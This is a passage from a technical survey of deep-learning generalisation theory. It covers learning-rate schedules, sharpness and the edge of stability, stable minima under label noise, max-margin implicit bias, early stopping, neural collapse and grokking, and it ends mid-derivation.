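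The best results came only from starting in the band of medium rates just above the boundary with the low ones. After such a start, every low rate tried in the second stage gave an equally good solution, better than any network trained at a constant low rate. The error stayed low along the straight line between these solutions in weight space, which suggests that the first stage had found a wide basin of good solutions. After a start at higher medium rates, the second stage gave worse solutions that differed from one another, unless the rate fell gradually through the good band. In a test with artificial features, the networks from the good band relied on the fewest and most relevant features.

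A moderate rate for SGD is therefore slightly too high for it to converge. This boundary is different from 2/s, because full-batch gradient descent still reaches the target loss above 2/s, whereas SGD at the best starting rates doesn't converge until the rate is lowered.

Lower final sharpness alone is unlikely to explain the benefit of starting at a high learning rate. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate, the sharpness climbed to the new, higher limit, so a network that finishes at a low rate can lose much of the flatness that the high rate imposed. Yet Wang and Roberts found that high rates early in training gave gains in test performance that lasted after the rate had decayed. The basin the network had entered before the decay, or the features it had learned by that point, would explain this better.

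### Whether flat solutions predict better

Many researchers nonetheless believe that flat solutions generalise better because they are flat. The usual argument is that new data shifts the loss surface slightly, and a small shift hardly changes the loss at a flat minimum. Wang and Roberts defend this view. In their experiments, test performance improved only once η was high enough to make training unstable, and it improved along with flatness. They report that the flattening persists under SGD, where it matters more than the noise of small batches, and that modifying the Adam optimiser to bring back instabilities also improves generalisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, often improves test accuracy too.

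One objection is that sharpness can change when the function doesn't, as it does between (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) in the two-weight model. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues therefore used adaptive sharpness, which measures how much the loss rises when each weight changes in proportion to its size. In the two-weight model, the corresponding curvature is 2 at every exact fit. They also rescaled the classifiers' outputs in some tests, because multiplying all the scores of a network with 100% training accuracy by a large enough constant makes its cross-entropy flatter without changing any prediction.

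Even so, adaptive sharpness was a poor guide to test error. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of regularisation, its rank correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Andriushchenko and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and the language model BERT. Across their experiments, sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error, and a higher learning rate improved results in some cases and worsened them in others. On data that differed from the training distribution, sharper solutions often did better.

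A simple model may show why earlier studies found a link. In matrix sensing, the task is to recover a large matrix of small rank r (the number of independent rows) from a limited number of random measurements. Gradient descent can search for it as a product of two matrices, with far more weights than measurements. Wu and colleagues describe a proof that, if the matrix is d × d and the number of measurements is at least a constant times rd, the flattest exact fit is the true matrix. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 has 10,000 entries, but rd is only 200. They measure flatness by the sum of all the curvatures, not the largest one. The same result holds for a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs.

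Flatness predicts test error well here, but the flattest fits also have nearly the smallest norm. Matveev and colleagues suspect that flat solutions in such problems generalise well only because they lie close to solutions of small norm, for which there has long been a separate theory. When flatness and small norm do not occur together, as in the table above, neither reliably predicts test error. Wu and colleagues warn that very flat minima can overfit, and Cohen and colleagues explicitly made no claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation. The learning rate clearly controls sharpness, but the evidence that sharpness then controls test error is much weaker, because changing η also alters the norm, the order of learning and the features.

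### Drawing exact fits at random

All these comparisons still involve gradient descent of some kind. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports the common belief that the implicit bias of such methods is a key reason why networks generalise. Experimenters can test this belief directly without an optimiser, by drawing random weights and keeping them only if the network classifies every training example correctly. Chiang and colleagues named this procedure Guess and Check in 2023. Wilson cites an experiment of this kind as evidence that good fits outnumber bad ones.

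*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares such networks with SGD-trained ones, keeping only those with no training error in both groups. The share of random networks that fit the training data perfectly also measures how well the architecture suits the data. With two classes, random labelling would fit n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 examples and one in 10³⁰ for 100. Architectures that favour the right kind of function fit the data more often. Networks that tend to give every input the same label can fit it less often when n is small. The method is practical only for very small training sets. For the 5,000 ten-class images of Matveev and colleagues, random guessing would succeed once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts, so the question needs a theoretical answer for networks of ordinary size.

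Fitting the training data exactly does not guarantee good generalisation. Mücke and Steinwart (2025), in *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime*, prove for least-squares regression that large enough deep networks have some exact fits with very good generalisation guarantees and others that fail in the worst possible way. For example, one network might follow a sensible rule except in tiny regions around the training inputs, where it matches their labels. Another might match the labels in the same regions but follow an absurd rule everywhere else. Whether the optimiser matters depends on how common each kind of fit is.

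Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) showed that most weight settings that fit the training data can generalise well if each weight takes one of a limited number of values and a small network produced the labels without noise. The simplest version of their argument is a count of weight settings. Suppose the large network reproduces the small one whenever k particular weights have the right values, whatever the other weights are. These k weights are the ones within a copy of the small network and the ones that would let other units interfere with it. If each weight has q possible values, at least a share 1/qᵏ of all settings reproduces the small network. A network with an error rate of at least ε fits n random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Once εn is well above k ln q, nearly all the settings that fit the data have an error rate below ε.

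The number of weights in the large network affects this condition only through k. For a small network of width 10 inside one of width 1,000 and depth 10, k is about 100,000, while the large network has 10 million weights. With 16 values per weight, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would still take about 2.8 million examples, more than 50 times the CIFAR-10 training set.

Madhow and Wang extended the argument to continuous weights. An exact copy of the small network then has probability zero, so they need a neighbourhood of weight settings that behave almost like it. The effects of small weight changes can grow from layer to layer, which is why their bound also includes the small network's depth d.

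Random exact fits can even make no errors on new data, and *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) gives a theorem about such cases. In the two-weight model, for example, if the true label always equals the input, one correctly labelled example restricts the weights to the curve xy = 1. Every pair of weights on this curve gives the correct function, so it doesn't matter which pair an optimiser or a random draw produces.

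These theorems make good generalisation without an optimiser plausible, but they don't make the learning rate irrelevant. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that networks trained at low rates still generalise worse, which would not happen if almost all exact fits of a practical network were equally good. Chen and El Alaoui's simulations of linear classifiers, in which gradient descent beat the typical exact fit, also suggest that exact fits differ in quality. The architecture may account for most of the difference between a useful network and a useless one, and the learning rate may determine how good a useful network is.

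Wrong labels further weaken the case that a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data will generalise. Madhow and Wang let an opponent change a share ε of the training labels by a limited amount, then draw a network at random from those that fit all the labels, including the corrupted ones. For a large enough data set and a suitably deep network of width W, the error is at most of the order of Wε. With 1% of the labels corrupted and a width of 1,000, this bound is about 10 before constants, so it guarantees nothing.

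## Noisy labels that a large learning rate does not fit

A high learning rate can keep gradient descent from fitting noisy labels exactly, meaning with zero training loss. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved this for regression with one input variable in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLUs, and full-batch gradient descent trains all its weights on half the mean squared error. Each label is the value of a true function plus Gaussian noise of variance σ².

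### From a limit on sharpness to a limit on bending

With one input, such a network computes a chain of straight line segments, like the zigzag that Zhang and colleagues constructed. Each hidden unit changes the slope at one input value, and the size of the change is the absolute value of the product of the unit's input and output weights. The sum of these sizes, called the total variation of the slope, measures how much the function bends. It is 0 for a straight line and 4 for a tent with slopes 2 and −2.

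Bending raises the sharpness, so the stability limit 2/η also restricts how much the function can bend.

The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is the sum of two parts. One comes from the gradients of the predictions, and the other multiplies each example's error by the second derivatives of its prediction. At an exact fit every error is zero, so only the gradient part remains. Its largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient of the predictions over the training examples.

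The constant that the network adds to its output shifts every prediction equally, so it contributes 1 to that squared length. Now take a hidden unit with input weight u and output weight v that switches on at t and is active on a share p of the examples. Let m be the average input of those examples and D their average distance from t. The average gradients for the unit's output weight, input weight and bias then have sizes p|u|D, p|vm| and p|v|. Their squares add up to p²(u²D² + v²(1 + m²)), which is at least

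2 × p²D√(1 + m²) × |uv|,

because a² + b² is never less than 2ab. The last factor, |uv|, is the slope change at t. Let g(t) stand for p²D√(1 + m²), taking the smaller of its values for the two sides of t, and let the weighted bending be the sum of all slope changes, each multiplied by g at its position. The sharpness of an exact fit is then at least 1 + 2 × (weighted bending). Since it can be at most 2/η,

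weighted bending ≤ 1/η − ½.

Rotem Mulayoff, Tomer Michaeli and Daniel Soudry proved this bound for exact fits in 2021. Qiao and colleagues extended it to networks that leave some error. The error part of the matrix can then cancel some of the curvature, but only a limited amount, and the bound becomes

weighted bending ≤ 1/η − ½ + x_max × (root-mean-square training error),

where x_max is the size of the largest input, or 1 if that is larger. If the network fits the labels at least as well as the true function does, the last term is of order σx_max, up to logarithmic factors. The number of hidden units does not appear, so a wider network gets no extra room to bend.

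The limit is much stricter in the middle of the data than near the ends. For inputs spaced evenly from −1 to 1, g is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.0013 at 0.8, because only a tenth of the examples lie beyond 0.8. At η = 0.4, the weighted bending of an exact fit can be at most 2, so a single bend can change the slope by up to about 14 at the centre and about 1,500 at 0.8.

### Why an exact fit needs a rate of order 1/n²

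An exact fit to noisy labels has to bend a lot. With n evenly spaced inputs, neighbours are of order 1/n apart but their labels differ by about σ, so the slopes between them are of order σn. The slope changes by a similar amount at almost every point, so the total bending is of order σn². Qiao and colleagues proved that if the labels are pure noise, the weighted bending of every exact fit is also of this order, with high probability. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle on an exact fit unless η is at most of order 1/n², however wide the network is.

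For inputs from −1 to 1 and σ = 1, the fit that joins neighbouring labels with straight lines has a weighted bending of roughly 0.036n². It is therefore stable only at learning rates η below about 0.0028 with 100 examples and 0.000028 with 1,000.

The result suggests another reason why noisy labels take longer to fit. It is consistent with the convergence proofs for very wide networks, which assume a learning rate low enough for the network.

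### How well the smoother function predicts

At higher learning rates, gradient descent can settle only on functions that leave some of the noise unfitted. Qiao and colleagues proved that, within the range of the data, the squared distance between such a function and the true function is of order n^(−4/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster with n for all functions of limited bending. The worst-case error of kernel machines, and of any other method that predicts a weighted sum of the labels, provably shrinks more slowly.

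The exponent comes from a trade-off between bias and variance. A chain of k straight lines can follow a function of limited bending with a squared error of about 1/k⁴, and estimating roughly k numbers from n noisy labels adds about k/n. The two terms are equal when k is about n^(1/5), which makes each about n^(−4/5). With 100,000 examples, this means about 10 lines and an error of about 0.0001, ignoring constants.

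The theorem covers only the part of the data range where g is not too small, such as the middle two thirds for evenly spread inputs. It also requires that the true function have limited bending and that the network fit the training labels at least as well as the true function does. Qiao and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a network, but in their experiments it did so after a small number of steps.

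The experiments trained networks with 100 hidden units on 30 evenly spaced inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The labels came from a tent function with slopes 2 and −2, plus noise with σ = 0.5. By the same rough calculation as before, the lines that join these labels have a weighted bending of about 13 and are stable only for η below about 0.07. The tent's weighted bending is only about 0.26. Gradient descent with η = 0.4 settled on a simple curve with few bends, whereas η = 0.01 gave a curve that had more bends and followed the noise more closely.

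As the learning rate increased, the error against the true function fell and then rose. The learning rate had a role like that of model size in the classical bias-variance trade-off, because too high a rate rules out functions that bend enough to match the true one. At high rates, most of the hidden units moved their switching points outside the data range, so they no longer bent the function within it. These networks therefore changed their features substantially, unlike networks with a nearly constant tangent kernel.

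### Units that fire on few examples

With several inputs, the boundary where a hidden unit switches on is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves almost the same limit for this case, but the limit constrains the network much less. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly, a unit whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre has a g of order (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.9, that is 0.001 with one input and 10⁻¹² with ten. A unit this far out fires on a very small share of the examples, and g contains the square of that share, so the unit can have very large weights and still add almost nothing to the sharpness.

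There are also many more places for such units in high dimensions. In ten dimensions, 65% of a unit ball's volume lies within 0.1 of its surface, and the number of separate caps that planes can cut off grows exponentially with the dimension. A network can use different units to fit the noise of the few examples in each cap. Liang and colleagues call this neural shattering.

They prove that the generalisation gap of stable networks still vanishes as the data set grows, at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)). In the worst case, it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). With ten inputs, halving the gap could take about 4 million times as much data at the first rate and about 45 times as much at the second. For networks with small weights, which weight decay favours, the gap shrinks like n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it. Even with one input, the ends of the data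 range matter, because no method can guarantee that the error over the whole range falls faster than n^(−1/2) for the functions that the stability limit allows.

To test this, they trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 examples with ten inputs, a linear true function and noise of variance 1. At η = 0.9 without weight decay, the sharpness stayed near the stability limit of 2.2. The squared error against the true function, measured at the training inputs, was about 1.105. A network that fit all the noise would have an error of about 1 on the same measure, so stability had done almost nothing to prevent overfitting. Each unit fired on at most 10% of the examples.

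At η = 0.01 with weight decay of 0.1, all the units remained active and the error was only 0.055. The two runs differ in both learning rate and weight decay, so they do not isolate the effect of either. But a lower learning rate loosens the stability limit, so weight decay is the more likely cause of the improvement.

In another experiment, they varied the number of examples from 32 to 512. For networks with five inputs, the trend implies that ten times as much data lowers the error by about a fifth without weight decay and by more than two thirds with it. The learning rates again differed, at 0.2 without weight decay and 0.01 with it.

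### Data that is hard to shatter

Neural networks often predict well from inputs with thousands of dimensions, which seems to conflict with these rates. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, attribute the apparent conflict to the geometry of the data. They call data shatterable if planes can easily divide it into many small, separate groups.

Their proofs use the depth of a point, which is the smallest share of the data on one side of any plane through it. Depth can reach one half in the middle of the data and is near zero at the edge. If a unit bends the function at a point of depth 0.2, it must fire on at least 20% of the data, so its g cannot be tiny. The stability limit therefore constrains the function at deep points. At shallow points the proofs assume the worst case, so the bound is good only if few examples lie there.

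Data near a few low-dimensional subspaces is hard to shatter. Along a straight line of data, a unit can switch on at only one point, however its switching plane is oriented in the full space. Liang and colleagues prove that when the inputs fill several m-dimensional balls inside a space of much higher dimension d, the generalisation gap shrinks with the number of training examples n like n^(−1/(2m+4)), whatever d is. For data on lines (m = 1), 64 times as much data halves the gap.

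Data on the surface of a sphere is the opposite extreme, because a plane can slice off a cap that contains any one example and no others. The network can then fit each example with its own unit. Suppose that unit outputs |y| for its example, where y is the label, and has an output weight of 1 or −1. On a sphere of radius 1, the gradient of that example's prediction with respect to the unit's weights has squared length y² + 2, and gradients of this kind for different examples do not overlap. Averaging over the n examples divides this by n, and the output constant adds 1, so

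sharpness ≤ 1 + (D² + 2)/n,

where D is the size of the largest label. With 1,000 examples and labels of size at most 1, the bound is 1.003, and gradient descent can settle at this exact fit for any η up to about 1.99. With a single input, the lines that join 1,000 pure-noise labels with σ = 1 have a sharpness of at least about 71,000.

In one experiment, Liang and colleagues trained networks in the same way on points from a sphere and points from 20 lines, both in 50 dimensions and with label noise of variance 1. On the sphere, the network quickly fitted the noisy labels, and its error against the true function was 1.02. Most units fired on less than 10% of the examples. On the lines, the error was 0.07, and many units fired on 10% to 40% of the examples. When they varied the dimension of the space containing the lines from 10 to 500, the rate at which the error fell with more data hardly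 changed.

They also compared 30,000 MNIST images with random Gaussian inputs, labelling both with the same true function. The network soon fitted the Gaussian data exactly but resisted overfitting on MNIST for tens of thousands of steps. MNIST images do not lie exactly on a few subspaces, so some of the protection against overfitting seems to remain when the structure is only approximate. The errors on MNIST were larger for images of low depth, as the theory predicts.

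### Why image classifiers still fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers fitted random labels even with a starting learning rate of 0.1. The theory does not rule this out, because their inputs had 2,352 dimensions, and units can isolate individual images more easily in that many dimensions than with one-dimensional inputs. Pure-noise images were also faster to fit than photographs, in line with the comparison between Gaussian inputs and MNIST.

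Zhang and colleagues also shrank the learning rate during training, so after 60 epochs the stability limit was more than 20 times as high as at the start. They used small batches and mostly deeper networks, whereas the theory covers two-layer networks trained with full-batch gradient descent and squared loss.

The loss function matters even with one-dimensional inputs. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (Qiao and Wang, 2025) studies the same network with cross-entropy and two classes. For n evenly spaced inputs and any labels, it constructs a network that gives every training example a score of size γ with the correct sign. The network's sharpness is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). With 1,000 examples and ignoring constants, this is about 450 for a score of 10 and 0.04 for a score of 20. A network with large enough scores can therefore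 fit any labels and still be almost flat.

In Qiao and Wang's experiments, with 80 to 400 examples, gradient descent at a constant learning rate did not converge to such fits, especially when there were many examples. They prove that the stability limit still restricts how much the network's function can bend wherever its predictions are uncertain. A network usually starts out uncertain everywhere, so the limit may stop it from bending enough to become confident about the wrong labels. This is only a possible explanation, because their theory does not track how the network changes during training.

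### Wrong labels that a high rate fits sooner

A high learning rate does not slow the fitting of every wrong label. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a network with two hidden layers to separate cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, using squared loss and 10,000 images. They tracked four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, typical images with flipped labels, and images altered to lie far from their class.

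When the sharpness first reached 2/η, one copy of the network continued training at the same learning rate η and another at half that rate. Compared at equal values of learning rate × steps, the copy at the original rate, which stayed at the stability limit, fitted the mislabelled and altered images faster, and the copy at the lower rate fitted the typical and boundary images faster.

Kwag and colleagues explain that a group gains from the instability if its gradient points along the steepest direction of the loss and does not fade. When they moved the altered images in random directions instead of a shared one, most of the advantage disappeared. With cross-entropy, the gradients of confidently fitted images shrink, and only the mislabelled group still benefited. They also connect the effect to neural shattering, because images altered in a shared direction produced rarely active units with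 large weights.

The experiment measures how fast the network learns a few unusual examples during part of training, not whether it eventually fits noise spread over the whole data set. The effect also occurred in convolutional networks and with other optimisers, but it weakened as the number of classes grew. Still, the result means that a high learning rate cannot serve as a general filter for wrong labels.

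### Good predictions without an exact fit

Noise added on purpose can also prevent an exact fit. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network on inputs with two patches, one containing a weak signal that determines the class and the other containing random noise. The original labels are all correct. Ordinary gradient descent brings the training loss close to zero by memorising the noise patches, and its test error is at least 24%, compared with 50% for guessing.

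Huang and colleagues then flipped a new, small random share of the labels at every step. The training loss stayed high, but the test error became tiny when the inputs had many more dimensions than the square of the number of examples. The flips keep disturbing what the network has memorised about each example, while the signal that all the examples share keeps growing. Their proof assumes a small learning rate, so the benefit does not come from the stability limit.

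Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, describe linear regression problems where an exact fit predicts badly even though the labels contain no noise. Their simplest example has one training input, with a label of 1, a signal coordinate of 9, and 1,600 irrelevant coordinates whose squares add up to 1,600. In new inputs, the signal coordinate is random with variance 81, the irrelevant coordinates are random with variance 1 each, and the label is the signal coordinate divided by 9.

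One gradient step from zero gives a weight vector of η times the training input. A step size of η = 1/1,681 fits the training example exactly but puts too little weight on the signal. Its test error is 0.907, barely better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. A step size of η = 0.0099 gives the lowest test error, 0.196, but it predicts about 16.7 for the training example, whose label is 1, so its training error is 246. Ranade and Sahai call this benign misfitting.

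With more examples, the same thing happens over a range of data set sizes, from about 5 to about 500 examples if the signal has 100 times the variance of each of 50,000 irrelevant coordinates. Well inside this range, every weighted sum of the training inputs that predicts well has a higher training error than always predicting zero. At 500 examples, the minimum-norm exact fit has a test error of about 0.25, which the best weighted sum reaches with about 15 examples.

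One pass of SGD with a large constant learning rate finds such predictors. In the one-example case, the best rate is more than eight times the limit above which repeated steps on the same example diverge, and it works only because training uses the example once. Stable-minima theory concerns functions at which repeated steps can settle. The one-pass result covers linear predictors and an idealised training set in which the irrelevant parts of different inputs are at right angles. Ranade and Sahai also show that a nonlinear combination of the examples can avoid the large training error.

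## Training on after training accuracy has reached 100%

Under cross-entropy, a classifier that already gets every training example right continues to change, because its loss can always fall further.

### The widest margin

The simplest case is a linear classifier, as in logistic regression. With labels y of 1 or −1, the loss on an example x is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w·x) is positive if the classifier is right. If the data are separable, meaning that some weight vector w makes every m positive, no finite weights minimise the loss, and the weights grow without limit as training continues. The predicted class depends only on their direction.

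Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the limit of that direction. After t steps at a constant learning rate below the stability limit,

w = ŵ ln t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example an m of at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ defines the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The limit does not depend on the learning rate or the starting weights, although the starting weights do matter in linear regression.

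Once m is large, an example contributes about e^(−m) times its input to the gradient. The examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, soon supply almost all of the gradient, and the weights become a weighted sum of these examples, as ŵ is. The process is slow because each time m rises by 1, the gradient shrinks by a factor of about 2.7, so the next rise takes about 2.7 times as many steps. The loss falls like 1/t after t steps, but the error in the direction of the weights shrinks only like 1/ln t.

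For example, take two training examples with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2), both labelled 1, and use the simpler loss e^(−m), which is almost the same when m is large. If training starts from zero and takes small steps, the weights are ln(1 + s) and ½ ln(1 + 4s), where s is the learning rate times the number of steps. In the maximum-margin direction, the second weight is half the first.

| s = η × steps | Total training loss | Second weight ÷ first weight |
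|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0124 | 0.649 |
| 10,000 | 0.000125 | 0.575 |
| 100 million | 0.0000000125 | 0.538 |
| limit | 0 | 0.5 |

Halving the remaining gap requires squaring the number of steps. These late changes can still alter predictions. The classifier puts the new input (1, −1.8) in the negative class until s reaches about 260,000, when the training loss is about five millionths, and then switches to the positive class.

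Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that increasing the step size as the gradient vanishes can improve the convergence rate from 1/ln t to ln t/√t for linear models with exponential loss. After a million steps, ignoring constants, the faster rate gives 0.014 instead of 0.07.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error rate on those images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident about its remaining mistakes, which raises the loss even if there are fewer of them. They therefore advise using the held-out error rate instead of the loss to decide when to stop. Most of the improvement came before the network fit the training set exactly. At epoch 400, when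 the training error was still 0.07%, the held-out error had already fallen to 9.1%.

### Learning rates that start out unstable

*Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) proves that instability can speed up logistic regression, as an earlier section described. If no input is longer than 1, the sharpness of the logistic loss is never greater than the loss itself. Once the loss of an oscillating run drops below 1/η, the sharpness is therefore also below 1/η, half the stability limit of 2/η, and the loss falls at every step after that.

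For a large learning rate η, the oscillating phase lasts at most on the order of η/γ² steps, where γ is the largest possible margin. After that, the loss falls like 1/(ηt). A larger learning rate thus lengthens the oscillating phase and speeds up the one after it, so the best rate for a fixed number of steps is proportional to that number. On 1,000 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 8, the loss fell steadily at η = 1/64, but at η = 1/16, 1/4 and 1 it oscillated first and then reached lower values.

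*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that, with a large constant learning rate η, the weight vector still approaches the maximum-margin direction at a rate of 1/ln t, even if training begins with oscillations. This guarantee no longer applies if η grows with the number of steps, as the fastest fall in loss requires. In that case, Wu and colleagues could bound the length of the weight vector only by a multiple of η, which is too loose to guarantee a good margin, and left open which classifier gradient descent finds.

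Later work went further by using step sizes that grow as the loss falls. According to the 2025 tutorial by Wu and colleagues, the average of the weights over about 1/γ² such steps (100 steps for a margin γ of 0.1) can have an arbitrarily small loss if η is large enough. No method that uses only full-batch gradients can guarantee separating the data in fewer steps, up to a constant factor.

### Stopping before the exact fit

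The maximum-margin limit is less desirable when the classes overlap. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied Gaussian inputs with random labels whose probabilities follow a true logistic rule, in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Even the best classifier misclassifies a fixed share of such data. But if the inputs vary in at least n directions, n training examples are almost surely separable, and gradient descent eventually fits every label, including the unlikely ones.

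The true rule's predictions have limited confidence, but the confidence of a model trained by gradient descent grows without limit. The model's expected loss on new data therefore tends to infinity, and its predicted probabilities stay wrong by a constant amount however much data there is. For every problem of this kind, if training stops at the right time, both the loss and the predicted probabilities approach the best possible values as the data set grows.

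In the theorem, training stops when the training loss first falls to that of a set of reference weights, which are the true weights or a simplified version of them. Nobody can know this loss in practice, so the result shows what a well-chosen stopping time can do but doesn't give a way to find one. The proof uses the fact that, one step before this point, the distance between the trained weights and the reference weights is at most the length of the reference weights. Early stopping therefore keeps the weights short, much as an explicit penalty does. Wu and colleagues compared stopping after t steps with adding the penalty ‖w‖²/(2ηt) to the loss. The two resulting weight vectors differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in length by a factor of at most about 3.4. This match is looser than the one between early stopping and ridge regression in the linear case.

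Some of the harm also shows up in the error rate. Suppose the signal lies in a few directions and the inputs vary in about n ln n directions, where n is the number of training examples. Every classifier with 100% training accuracy then has an error rate above the best possible by at least the order of 1/√(ln n). Ignoring constants, halving this excess would require increasing the data set from 1,000 examples to 10¹², whereas early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples for a small excess. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the excess error of the maximum-margin classifier may not shrink at all if the input variances decay fast. In their simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the test error and test loss were both low at a suitable stopping time and rose as the classifier began to fit every label.

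Wu also points out in *Benefits of Early Stopping GD for Logistic Regression* that getting close to the maximum-margin direction takes exponentially many steps, so in that sense almost every practical run stops early.

### Wrong labels in many dimensions

With many more dimensions, the maximum-margin classifier can fit wrong labels at almost no cost. Chatterji and Long (2021), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, considered two classes centred at μ and −μ in p dimensions, with independent noise of bounded size in each coordinate. An opponent may corrupt a small share q of the labels. They proved that, with high probability, the maximum-margin classifier has

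test error ≤ q + e^(−c‖μ‖⁴/p),

where c is a constant. If the opponent flips labels at random, no classifier can have an error below q. The bound needs p to exceed both n‖μ‖² and n² ln n by a constant factor. It is useful only if ‖μ‖² is well above √p. Ignoring constants, a million dimensions and a ‖μ‖² of 3,000 would allow about 300 examples.

The model uses the many irrelevant coordinates to fit the wrong labels, as linear regression uses the weak directions. Chatterji and Long prove that the exponential losses of any two training examples stay within a constant factor of each other, so a few mislabelled examples cannot dominate training, even though the loss is largest on examples that are hard to fit.

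Adding irrelevant features reduces test error only up to a point. In a simulation with 100 examples, 5% of them with flipped labels, and 100 weakly informative features, the training error was zero in every run. As the total number of features grew from 100 to 3,000, the test error fell and then rose again. This is compatible with the lower bound of Wu and colleagues, which concerns only about n ln n directions, so the noise can spread over far fewer of them.

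### Neural collapse

Deep classifiers also develop a simple geometry late in training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven image data sets, continuing long after the training accuracy had reached about 100%. They examined the last-layer features, which are the numbers from which a network computes its class scores. Four changes occurred together, and they named the combination neural collapse:

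- The features of all training images in a class converged to their average, the class mean.
- Measured from their common centre, the class means became equally long and pointed as far away from one another as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1), which gives about 96 degrees for ten classes.
- The final layer's weights for each class lined up with its class mean.
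- The network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest.

Papyan and colleagues reported that test error fell and resistance to adversarial changes improved during the same phase. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) confirmed the collapse on training images in many settings but did not find it on test images. In some of its experiments, networks with more collapse had features that worked less well on a new task. The paper concludes that neural collapse mainly concerns optimisation, since a network could collapse perfectly on its training data and still guess at random on new inputs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) nevertheless describes neural collapse as a structure that can improve generalisation, and cites theory linking it to overparameterisation, the loss function and the course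 of training.

### Test accuracy that rises late

In these examples, continued training changes predictions gradually, but Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found a case in which test accuracy rose from chance to nearly 100% long after training accuracy had done so. Their data were complete tables of an operation on two symbols, such as division modulo 97. Numbers that differ by a multiple of 97 count as equal in this arithmetic, so 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100 = 97 + 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and had to complete the table from some of its entries. It was a small two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings that represent the symbols.

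In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy, measured on the other half, barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell again, a form of double descent over training time. They named the delayed rise in accuracy grokking.

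The delay before validation accuracy rises depends strongly on the amount of training data. In a table of products of permutations, when 25–30% of the entries were used for training, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the number of steps by five to eight. The time to fit the training data hardly changed. With larger training sets, training and validation accuracy rose closer together in time. For a table of one complicated polynomial's values, validation accuracy never rose within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the entries used for training.

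Of the changes to training that were tested, weight decay helped generalisation most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others. But it is not essential, because the best-known run generalised using Adam without weight decay. The network generalised only when the learning rate was within a range of about a factor of ten.

### From the kernel solution to a wider margin

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) explains the delay as a switch between two exact fits. The analysis covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a number k multiplies the output by k^L, where L is a constant such as the number of layers. Training starts from large weights, equal to α times a fixed vector for which the output is zero, and uses a small weight decay λ and steps small enough to approximate gradient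 flow.

At first, weight decay shrinks the weights without much changing their direction. If s is again the learning rate times the number of steps, their scale is about αe^(−λs), and the output is approximately

(αe^(−λs))^L × (change in direction · gradient of the output at the starting vector).

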